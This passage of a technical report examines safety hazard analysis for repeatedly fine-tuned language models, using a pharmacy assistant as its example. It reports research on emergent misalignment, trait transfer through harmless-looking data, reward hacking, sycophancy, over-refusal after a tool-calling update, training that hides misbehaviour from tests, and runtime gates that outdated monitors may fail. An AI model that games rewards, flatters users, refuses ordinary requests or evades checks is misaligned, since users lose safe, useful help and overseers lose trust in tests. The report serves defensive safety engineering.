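2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. Researchers fine-tune a "student" model on those requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about its preferences.

The student often picks up the teacher's trait, although its fine-tuning data never mentions cats. This happens most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model.

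Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They generated 10,000 training examples per run and discarded any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then asked the student model 50 questions about favourite animals, 100 times each. The share of its answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent before training to 50.4 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

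But the effect was fragile. That figure came from LoRA training at rank 32. The share was 1.0 per cent at rank 2 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, and the effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. The student had also trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and when the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the share fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

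Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that fits the shared-weights account. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. The easiest way for the student to imitate the teacher's numbers is to learn a similar shift, which also gives it the love of cats. A different model represents things differently, so training on the same numbers does not produce the same shift. When Blank and colleagues undid the learned shift in the student, more than half of the trait disappeared. They too found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

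The traits a student model acquires may not exactly match its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on numbers generated by a teacher often raises the probability of related traits as well.

A fondness for wolves is harmless, and this does not prove that a company will pass on something dangerous by accident. But the conditions are ordinary, because teams often train a model on text that an earlier version wrote. In the support assistant's record, for example, version 13 wrote the answers. If version 13 had picked up a bad habit, the habit might reach version 15 through replies about delivery times, and staff could read all 4,000 replies and find nothing wrong. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from a LoRA update without the training data, so weight diffs may eventually become readable.

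### Safety loss after harmless training

Concern about harmless data predates both of these findings. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that both models then gave more harmful responses on average than the originals. The models are long out of date, so the result alone is weak evidence about current ones.

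Fraser and colleagues tested the finding on two newer small models, using the same two collections with safety-related questions removed. They trained with five random seeds, saved 150 checkpoints, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Training on the collections' answers made the models comply with these requests more often in every case. Training on the same questions did far less damage when the researchers replaced the answers with ones the model itself had written before training. Apparently the harm came mostly from answers that were new to the model in content or style, rather than from the mechanics of training.

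Those were laboratory models, but Han and Takahashi used 15 benchmarks to test versions that people had published. Their safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls as a model complies with more harmful requests. Across eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the average score was 4.9 points below that of Meta's own instruction-following model. Across four versions of Qwen3-1.7B, the average was 0.7 points above the original model's score.

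The Llama average probably overstates the harm from fine-tuning. One of the eight models is Meta's raw model, from before the company trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Two others differ from the instruction-following model by the same amount as the raw model does, 18.3 per cent in the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, which suggests that their makers started from the raw model. If so, these two had no such safety training to lose. Without these three models, the average loss is only 0.9 points. The sample is also not random, and it includes models whose makers deliberately weakened the safeguards.

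Averages are a poor guide here. The table compares each version with its original, leaving out the raw model, the two that seem to descend from it and the deliberately unsafe ones. A negative number in the last column means the model refuses more harmless requests than its original.

| Original model | Purpose of the fine-tuning | Change in safety score | Change in acceptance of harmless requests |
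|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Calling software tools (first model) | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Calling software tools (second model) | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Following instructions with step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Calling software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |
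| Qwen3-1.7B | Checking other models' output | +0.5 | −23.0 |

Small differences mean little because the three language models that judged the answers often disagreed, but the large ones are harder to dismiss. A programming update made one model considerably less safe. Training to call software tools made another refuse far more requests of every kind, which could be a hazard if the assistant's users need urgent help. Either result would be hard to guess from the purpose of the training, and the three tool-calling models did not all change in the same direction.

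### Are these effects rare, small or predictable?

If side effects like these were rare, a team could reasonably save its effort for unusual updates. There is credible evidence that they are rare. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models consistently showed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, and the two newest models in the study by Domingues and colleagues changed least. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied.

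Rarity depends on the data, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 gave more misaligned answers on the general benchmark. Some of this is unsurprising, because the benchmark also asks about harm and safety, but seven of the models also became less truthful. Gemma-4-31B, one of the two resistant models, moved by 0.079 on average but by 0.425 on deception. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, replaces attention (the usual way of combining information from different words) with a different mechanism in 48 of its 64 layers, and the LoRA training did not change that mechanism. Its resistance may therefore come from the training method and not carry over to another one.

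Brittleness doesn't help the analyst much either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. But the cure depended largely on the lengths of the responses, and when the researchers evened those out, the models became susceptible again. An effect that depends on response length is a problem for a company whose update shortens the model's responses.

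For hazard analysis, the more important question is whether the effects are predictable, because a team can plan for a large effect if it can foresee it. The evidence is mixed. The controls show that training on bad answers does more harm than training on good ones. Knowing the subject matter also helps somewhat with prediction. With medical training, misalignment appeared early, together with the skill, whereas with code training it usually appeared late. Blank and colleagues measured how strongly the teacher's shift in activations changed the original model's answers, and used this to predict which of 16 animal preferences a student would pick up. The correlation was 0.75, but they knew in advance which animals to test.

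Harmless data can have the same effect as bad data. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that a model fine-tuned only on aesthetic preferences gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones, or 5.9 per cent. Another team had measured 4.0 per cent after training on misaligned code. The reward is not a reliable guide either. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found that models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks. A record that lists the reward as "passes the tests" would not show that the model had found a way to pass them without doing the work.

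The size of the weight change does not predict much about a model's behaviour either. The weights of the tool-calling version of Qwen3-1.7B had changed by only 0.1 per cent in the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, yet the model's scores for safety and for refusing harmless requests changed more than those of any other model in the table.

Finally, the outcome depends partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the seed. After four passes through the data, one model complied with 73 per cent of the unsafe requests and another with 82 per cent. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B with two different seeds, it became misaligned with one and showed no significant change with the other. In such cases an analyst could not have predicted the result from the record, however complete it was. Safety evidence therefore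 has to come from the checkpoint that users will receive, and a team that repeats a run with a new seed needs new evidence.

### Which fields help

The purpose field is the one people are most likely to fill in, but it is probably the least useful for finding side effects, because it mainly identifies the behaviour that somebody was already going to check.

The starting checkpoint is much more useful. An analyst can use it to determine whether the model had any safety training to lose and to trace earlier updates whose effects may still be present. For the support assistant, the analyst should also read the records of versions 13 and 14 and look for anything that later training might have hidden.

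An analyst should next ask who or what wrote the answers, whether the writer was an earlier version of the same model, and whether anyone checked a sample for errors rather than just for topic. Even a small proportion of bad answers can matter. Dubiński and colleagues still found misbehaviour when insecure code made up only 5 per cent of the mix. Answers in the model's own earlier style seem to do less damage, but they may pass on any bad trait the earlier model had. An analyst cannot tell from the record which will happen, and so should allow for both.

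The prompt format is easy to leave out of the record, but it may be the most practical entry. Conditional misalignment and subliminal learning both appeared most strongly when the test resembled the training. If the assistant was trained on messages inside a support-ticket template, testers should put unrelated questions inside that template, and also try the words and subjects that distinguish the new data. Testing only with standard questions in a blank chat window could easily miss the problem.

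Training settings are also useful because the team can change them. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps of a 40-step run. In five of the seven cases of misalignment after code training, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. They had no access to intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. After medical training, no stopping point both avoided the misalignment and kept 90 per cent of the skill. To stop early, the team also needs a test that detects when the unwanted behaviour begins.

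## Revising the hazard analysis when any behaviour may have changed

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a website assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines, orders and opening hours, and passes the chats it cannot handle to a pharmacist. Every two weeks, the company fine-tunes the assistant on transcripts of the pharmacists' chats so that it can handle more questions itself. The safety team wants to revise its hazard analysis just as often. It has an update record for each version, but this may contain no sign of which behaviour has changed.

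### The first analysis

The team starts with a full STPA, which begins by naming the losses. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a program that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. For that program they listed death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of patient privacy. The pharmacy's list could be much the same, with customers rather than babies at risk.

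Next come the hazards that can lead to those losses:

1. The assistant tells a customer that an unsafe dose or combination of medicines is safe.
2. The assistant fails to send a customer in danger to emergency care.
3. The assistant puts a customer off a medicine they need.
4. The assistant reveals one customer's health details to someone else.

The team then draws the control structure. The model team controls the assistant by choosing transcripts and training on them, and gets test scores and complaints as feedback. The assistant advises customers or refers them to a pharmacist, and its only feedback is what they type. Pharmacists can correct bad advice, but only in the chats that reach them. Rismani and colleagues warn that an AI component can change roles. The sepsis program advises doctors when they are free to ignore it, but it effectively controls them if the hospital makes them act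 on its alarms. The pharmacy's assistant has similar control over a customer who has nobody else to ask at midnight.

One of the assistant's control actions is to refer a customer to a pharmacist. STPA offers four ways in which that action could be unsafe:

| Referral | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A customer on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about taking ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. The assistant says it is fine. | 1 |
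| Given when it is unsafe | A customer with chest pain waits for a pharmacist instead of calling an ambulance. | 2 |
| Too late | A customer asks about taking a second dose, and the assistant refers them after they have taken it. | 1 |
| Ended too soon | The assistant cancels the referral because the customer is in a hurry. | 1 |

The last step is to work out why the assistant might do these things. In the warfarin case, it could have learned from the transcripts not to ask what else the customer takes. Pharmacists often approve a medicine without asking because they can see prescriptions on their screens, but the assistant cannot. The customer may also wrongly assume that the assistant has checked their record, and pharmacists who spot bad answers may have no way to tell the model team. Rismani and colleagues found both mistaken users and missing feedback between teams in their own cases.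 They also added a kind of cause that ordinary STPA seldom considers, in which retraining or wider use changes a system faster than its safeguards change.

### The argument from unchanged descriptions

Two weeks later, version 8 replaces version 7. The new transcripts come from the same pharmacists, and the assistant has the same tools, users and purpose. When the team repeats STPA, the losses, hazards and control diagram are the same, so the same questions about referrals lead to the same unsafe actions and causes. The repeated analysis doesn't show whether version 8 has stopped asking customers about blood thinners.

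Analysts work from a description of the system and from what they already know. If neither has changed, they have no reason to list new hazards, and any difference between the old and new lists would come from how much effort they put into each analysis.

FMEA has the same weakness. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that faults peculiar to machine learning, such as a flawed training set, all produce one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, and concludes that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis still applies. But this means that an FMEA row reading "assistant gives an incorrect answer" would be equally true of every version. Nouri and colleagues explain that carmakers usually recheck a HARA when the definition of the function under analysis changes, and that even a slightly different speed range can require a revised HARA. Fine-tuning on another batch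 of transcripts doesn't change the definition, so it would not prompt a recheck.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) provided good evidence for this argument in *Beyond the ML Model*, although this was not their aim. After holding workshops with 15 artists and interviewing 8 people who worked on text-to-image models, they applied FMEA and STPA to products that use such models. They analysed how the training data is prepared, how the model is built into a product, and how the product is used, and listed 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA. Some of the problems seemed to be new to the literature. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, and the model would then serve those groups badly.

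They did all this without any details of the model and count that as an advantage, which it is for a team that has bought a model from someone else. But a list that requires no knowledge of the model will apply equally well to the next version. They left out the model's internal design, which they found hard to divide into parts, and could not fully validate their predictions of failures that had not yet happened. The lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours in total. Repeating that for every update would take one person most of a two-week sprint and would be unlikely to find anything new.

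*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of AI tools that help with safety analysis. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, two documents that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. These are worth fixing, but they lie in the software and procedures around the model and would exist whichever version was running.

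### Better descriptions and better-informed analysts

The pharmacy's team arguably described its system too narrowly. The training data and the reward belong in the description because they shape the assistant's behaviour and can change with every update. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) takes this approach by applying guidewords to model development. It points out that analysing only the finished system cannot identify deviations in the development process, such as labelling mistakes or missing data.

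Suppose half of the new transcripts come from a week when the pharmacies were short of staff. The team could ask what the assistant might learn from rushed pharmacists, and add "skips questions about other medicines" to its scenarios. If the company began rewarding answers that customers rated highly, the team should expect flattery. OpenAI saw this in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that drew on users' ratings, among other changes.

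The team should accept this objection and widen its description, but that will help only when the data has a visible oddity that an analyst can connect to a behaviour. Nobody could have predicted a model's fondness for wolves by reading a list of three-digit numbers, and two training runs on identical data can produce models that differ in safety.

Checklists can also prompt new scenarios. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) lists types of failure in medical answers, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), leaving out important medical knowledge, and misjudging what is urgent. A team that had thought only about wrong facts might then realise that the assistant could approve a risky medicine because the customer clearly wants it to. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes that are more general, including drift between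 versions. For STPA itself, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. But a team gets most of the benefit the first time it uses such an aid, because two weeks later it would be going through the same checklist again.

Past incidents are more useful in this respect, because new ones keep occurring. Nouri and colleagues note that carmakers need to catalogue and analyse hazards discovered on the road. The pharmacy can do the same with complaints and with other companies' failures. However, somebody has to notice the first case, perhaps after it has done harm. Few analysts would have had reason to connect insecure code with bad medical advice before the work on emergent misalignment in 2025, though a competent analyst should do so now.

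With all of this help, the team would probably find a few new scenarios for many of its updates, but it still would not know whether any of them had come true in version 8.

### New tools, users and permissions

STPA is much more useful when the description does change. Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant look up prescriptions and send emails. The assistant could then reveal a customer's health details in new ways, which analysts can identify before anyone trains or tests a model.

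In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case. Their calendar assistant can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. The harm comes from combining tools that each worked correctly.

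Their adaptation of STPA produces a requirement that such emails contain only essential details. They turn this into a precise rule that no email may include event details the recipient has no right to see, and they want software outside the model to check every tool call against it. They tested the idea on a simplified mathematical model of the assistant. An automated search quickly found leaks without the rules, but found none in the sequences it checked after the rules were added. They had not yet built the enforcement software for a working assistant.

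A rule like this suits a company that keeps fine-tuning, because it does not depend on the model's weights. If the pharmacy's software releases a prescription record only to the customer who has logged in, that protection works equally well for versions 7 and 8. But the software cannot check whether advice about ibuprofen is correct, and it would not stop the assistant from repeating a name memorised from the transcripts.

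New users and uses also give analysts a place to start. If the chain offers the assistant to care homes, the questions will come from staff looking after residents who take many medicines at once. The team can ask which of its old assumptions fail there, such as that customers know what they are taking.

STPA can also identify general risks from updates. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses it with two related methods to study a coding assistant inside an AI company. One hazard in the paper is that the safeguards do not match the model's abilities. For example, an upgrade can change the assistant's behaviour overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model. The pharmacy should take this seriously if it tuned a filter for dangerous answers on version 7's way of writing. But the hazard applies to every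 update, so the team cannot use it to decide which ones to worry about.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they had no operational data on how often each might occur. FMEA can use such data. Analysts commonly score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses a frequency scale that runs from failure rates below 0.01 per cent to rates above 5 per cent. If version 7 almost never missed the danger of ibuprofen with warfarin and version 8 missed it 6 per cent of the time, the frequency score should go from 1 to 10, and the total would rise tenfold. Analysts would have to measure version 8's failure rate before they could update the score.

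There is no direct evidence of how many hazards introduced by retraining would be caught by STPA. Carlucci and colleagues did not repeat their analysis after retraining a model, and neither did Rismani and colleagues in either of their studies.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Dangerous advice about warfarin is the pharmacy's equivalent of the hazards that ISO 21448 covers in cars. Under the standard, such a hazard arises when a circumstance, called the triggering condition, exposes a shortcoming in specification or performance, called a functional insufficiency. For example, the assistant might recognise the word "warfarin" but miss the danger when a customer writes "my blood thinners". The assistant's failure to understand that phrase is the insufficiency, and the customer's use of it is the triggering condition.

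In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) show how a team relying on ISO 26262 alone could overlook such a hazard. In their example, a car that can steer itself on motorways is on an ordinary road beside one, gets its position wrong and offers to take over the steering. They rate severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, which ISO 26262 classes as only "quality management". But in their ISO 21448 analysis, the remaining risk needs a closer look because severity and controllability are both above zero.

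ISO 21448 also classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. According to Nouri and colleagues, the aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level before release. Fine-tuning can make these classifications wrong. The team may have classified a question as harmless because version 7 answered it well, but version 8 may answer it dangerously. After an update, the team therefore has to test scenarios it had good reason to consider settled.

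ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), addresses retraining more directly. It has a section on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying an AI component, and another on periodically re-evaluating the argument that the component is safe. Abbaspour and colleagues report that any modified AI system needs fresh approval before it returns to operation. Retraining is therefore enough to prompt new safety work, even if the function's definition stays the same. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a section on safety analysis based on test results. This matters for the argument from unchanged descriptions, because test results can differ between two versions with the same description. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so the details may change.

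*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The pharmacy would have to do a similar conversion for its assistant.

### From hazards to tolerable rates

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives an example of setting requirements for stop-sign detection. Engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. They then use the number of signs a car should meet over that distance to work out the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign many times as the car approaches, so they also consider how many sightings the car needs and its stopping distance. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign in 95 per cent of video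 frames within 80 metres. A second requirement limits false detections to less than 1 per cent of frames, because a car that stops for no reason may get hit from behind.

The pharmacy can do a similar calculation. Suppose that in 400 conversations per fortnight, a customer mentions one medicine and asks about another that conflicts with it. That makes 10,400 conversations a year. Suppose also that half of these customers would follow wrong advice, while a label or a pharmacist would stop the rest. If the company will tolerate one customer a year taking a dangerous combination because of the assistant, the highest acceptable error rate is

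1 / (10,400 × 0.5) = 1 / 5,200,

or about 0.02 per cent.

The limit of one customer a year is a judgment that the model team should not make alone. Abbaspour and colleagues mention several principles for setting such limits, including that a new system should be at least as safe overall as what it replaces. The chain could therefore measure how often its own pharmacists make this mistake and use that rate as a ceiling.

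The table pairs each hazard with behaviour that testers can count. The rates after the first are purely illustrative.

| Hazard | Behaviour to measure | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an unsafe dose or combination safe | Approves a medicine that conflicts with one the customer has mentioned | 1 in 5,200 such conversations |
| Fails to send a customer to emergency care | Does not urge emergency help in its first reply to a description of an emergency | 1 in 10,000 such messages |
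| Puts a customer off a medicine they need | Tells a customer to stop a prescribed medicine without referring them to a pharmacist | 1 in 2,000 questions about prescribed medicines |
| Puts a customer off a medicine they need | Refuses a routine question about how to take a medicine | 1 in 50 such questions |
| Reveals health details | Repeats a real person's details from the transcripts or from someone else's record | 1 in 1,000,000 replies |

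The limit on refusals has the same purpose as the limit on false stop signs. Without it, the model team could meet most of the other limits with an assistant that refused every request. Some of the limits are so low that confirming the assistant meets them would take very large tests.

The company should set the limits before it sees results for the new checkpoint. If the observed risk is too high, Abbaspour and colleagues would tighten the requirements on the AI component, for example by making the car hand back control when its confidence falls below 0.85 instead of 0.80. The pharmacy could make its assistant refer more customers to pharmacists, or keep version 7, but it should not raise the tolerable rate so that version 8 passes.

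## Limiting what an update can change

The pharmacy's team now knows how often its assistant may make each kind of mistake, but it must recheck every limit after each update because any behaviour may have changed. Incremental analysis would work again if the team could restrict an update so that known parts of the old analysis stayed valid. Researchers have tried to do this by bounding the weights, constraining or repairing the training, and surrounding the model with other software.

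### Certified limits on the weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a way to guarantee part of a model's performance before anyone has chosen the new training data:

1. Write a specification, which consists of a score for each test example and a limit on the average score. In their experiments, it was a minimum accuracy on a task the model had already learned.
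2. Find a safe box around the current weights, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. An optimiser widens the box as far as it can while every model inside it still meets the specification.
3. Train on the new data, and move any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest limit.

Checking every possible model in the box is the hard part. To do this, the method calculates the lowest and highest value that each number passing through the network could take. It then gives the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. If the correct label still scores highest, every model in the box classifies that example correctly.

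For example, a classifier with two weights might refer a customer to a pharmacist if the weights add up to more than zero. The weights are now 2 and −1, and the box allows 1.5 to 2.5 for the first and −1.4 to −0.6 for the second. The lowest possible total is 0.1, so every model in the box refers this customer. If training proposes 1.2 and −0.9, the method raises the first weight to 1.5. The proposed weights add up to 0.3 and would also have led to a referral, so the method blocks some harmless changes.

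The guarantee must also allow for the test examples being only a sample. With *N* examples and a confidence of 1 − β, the certified error rate on the sample must be below the limit by at least

√(ln(1/β) / 2*N*).

For 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. The pharmacy tolerates one error in 5,200 conversations about conflicting medicines, so it would need about 40 million examples to get the margin that small. A formula suited to rare errors would reduce this to about 15,600, but every model in the box would have to get all of those examples right.

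Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only one network in full, a small three-layer one that recognised handwritten digits. For photographs of objects, they bounded and updated only the final part of a larger network. For text, they froze five companies' embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and certified a single layer on top that detected hate speech. When they updated that layer on five other collections of comments, it kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the original task, though sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one.

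The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In one digit test, a model confined to the basic box reached only 20 per cent accuracy on its second task. The best result, 73 per cent, required a sample of the second task's data to compute the box. The calculated ranges also get looser with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network can become practically frozen. This is a serious obstacle for large language models, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not certify any generated text.

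The specification also limits what can be guaranteed, because it needs a numerical score and examples typical of future use. This suits a requirement such as "chooses the correct label" but not "gives safe advice about medicines, however the customer asks". The guarantee also covers only average performance. A guaranteed accuracy of 95 per cent allows 5 per cent of answers to be wrong, and all of those could be about warfarin. After a certified update, the team can assume that average performance on the specified task is still above the limit, but it cannot assume anything about a particular answer or about unspecified behaviour.

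### Constraints during training and repairs afterwards

The methods that researchers have tried on whole language models are less strict. They make unwanted changes less likely without ruling them out.

Some methods modify LoRA, which trains a small add-on while the model's original weights stay frozen. SaLoRA, for example, is designed to preserve the model's internal response to unsafe requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model's refusal rate was 99 per cent after harmless training with SaLoRA and 95 per cent with ordinary LoRA. But when 5 per cent of the training data was openly harmful, attacks still succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

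Another option is to penalise the model during training whenever its output probabilities move away from the original model's. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) explains that when this penalty is applied uniformly, a weak one doesn't preserve safety and a strong one stops the model from learning its task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, showed that the penalty can block learning, using arithmetic tasks in which the symbols had swapped meanings. Models reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy with ordinary training and at most 1 per cent with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

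Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing selected good answers into the training data. They chose answers to which an aligned model gave a much higher probability than misaligned models did, and excluded refusals. Adding 5 per cent of such data reduced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model by an average of 94 per cent. In a separate test, adding randomly chosen good answers did not reduce what a smaller Qwen model learned from rewards on maths problems. Another method pushes the model towards an "evil" personality during training so that the weights adjust to counteract the push. It reduced misalignment slightly more than the selected answers did, but at the same strength it cut accuracy on the maths problems from 91 to 38 per cent.

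These figures need careful reading because Kaczér and colleagues measured general misalignment with Betley's eight questions in three formats, and Dubiński and colleagues have shown that mixed-in data can hide misbehaviour from such questions. The added data also did not reduce misalignment within the subject of the training. When a model was trained on bad medical advice, about 52 per cent of its answers to medical questions were misaligned, with or without the added data. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they did not want their method to interfere with the customer's training task. For a pharmacy, however, the method would not reduce the main hazard, which is bad medical advice.

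The choice of safety data can greatly affect how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on seven tasks with 1 per cent of extra safety examples. Harmful requests succeeded 59 per cent of the time with randomly chosen examples, and 14 per cent with examples where the model's own answer fell furthest short of a refusal. They also found that a higher learning rate usually improved task performance but did more damage to safety, so a team that tunes only for the task may choose the more dangerous setting.

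Even well-chosen data can fail to address a problem if nobody knows where it is. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 sensible answers about research, such as advice to keep data so that others can check the results. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. Their rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4 per cent to between 12 and 31 per cent, while their scores on general alignment tests hardly changed.

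Adding 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but 50 examples about privacy brought the rate back to its original level. The pharmacy could have the same problem if its transcripts taught the assistant to tell people to finish their antibiotics, and it then told a customer with a severe rash to keep taking the medicine that caused it. A few examples about drug reactions would fix this, but the team would only know to add them if it had already thought of the hazard.

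Repairs after training are convenient for frequent updates because a team can prepare one patch and reuse it. Han and Takahashi compared an original model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and turned the difference into a small, removable addition to the weights. They compared this patch with two earlier ones on eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows the average change in points, and higher is better.

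| Patch | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter (the new patch) | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

The new patch made three of the eight versions worse overall. On versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the safety score by 5.6 points but lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 7.6 and the score for general ability by 2.5. A patched model therefore needs its own tests, like any other new model.

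Those tests can also mislead. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and that an automatic judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A constraint that only kept the model coherent could therefore look like a safety improvement.

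A team also cannot rely on keeping each update small. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a model that seemed aligned until a single harmless training step made it misaligned. The researchers built the model to behave this way and do not claim that ordinary training often produces such models. Even so, a team cannot assume that a particular behaviour is unchanged just because an update was small or met any of these constraints.

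### Safeguards outside the model

Engineers can also leave the model itself unrestricted and limit what it can do. In the Simplex architecture, an untrusted high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the situation becomes unsafe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the architecture for testing new controllers and updating systems while they run.

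At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car in the braking example travels 4 metres before the brakes respond and another 25 while stopping. If a monitor switches to the conventional brakes before the gap to a stationary obstacle falls below 29 metres, the car will stop in time whatever its AI driving software commands. This argument does not depend on the software's weights, so it still holds after fine-tuning. However, it assumes that the monitor detects the obstacle, and Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, regard the limited performance of such monitors as a major bottleneck.

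Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved when a safety argument can rest entirely on the outer layer. They consider a gate that approves or rejects each action a model proposes, with a fallback for rejected actions. The argument needs three things:

- The model has no way around the gate.
- Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback is safe.
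- The set of actions the gate would approve almost never contains an unsafe one, whatever model is behind it.

The chance of a safety violation is then at most the sum of the gate's error probabilities over all decisions, plus the chance that the advance safety argument fails. With 1,000 decisions, an error probability of one in a million for each, and a one-in-10,000 chance that the advance argument fails, the total is at most 0.11 per cent. The company can fine-tune or replace the model without a new safety argument, as long as it does not change the gate or fallback. A worse model would trigger the fallback more often, which would make the product less useful but no less safe.

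A gate that is reliable on each proposal may not satisfy the third condition. If it wrongly approves 5 per cent of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, a model that makes ten unsafe attempts has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one approved. With 50 attempts, the chance is 92 per cent. This matters for language models because developers often have them write several drafts and use the first one that passes.

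Text filters have a related weakness, because an error rate measured on version 7's replies may not hold for version 8. The new version's mistakes may be worded differently, and the filter may miss more of them. The update would then invalidate the evidence for the filter as well as for the model. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes the same distinction between safeguards that enforce precise rules and checks on meaning, which remain probabilistic and depend on calibration.

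### Harms the outer layer cannot recognise

Two customers ask the pharmacy's assistant whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. One takes warfarin but does not mention it. The assistant tells both that ibuprofen is fine, and a gate that checks only the conversation receives the same text both times.

Wan and colleagues proved that no gate can handle such a pair well. Let α be its chance of approving the reply to the customer in danger, β its chance of blocking the reply to the other customer, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the two cases look to it. Then

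α + β + δ ≥ 1.

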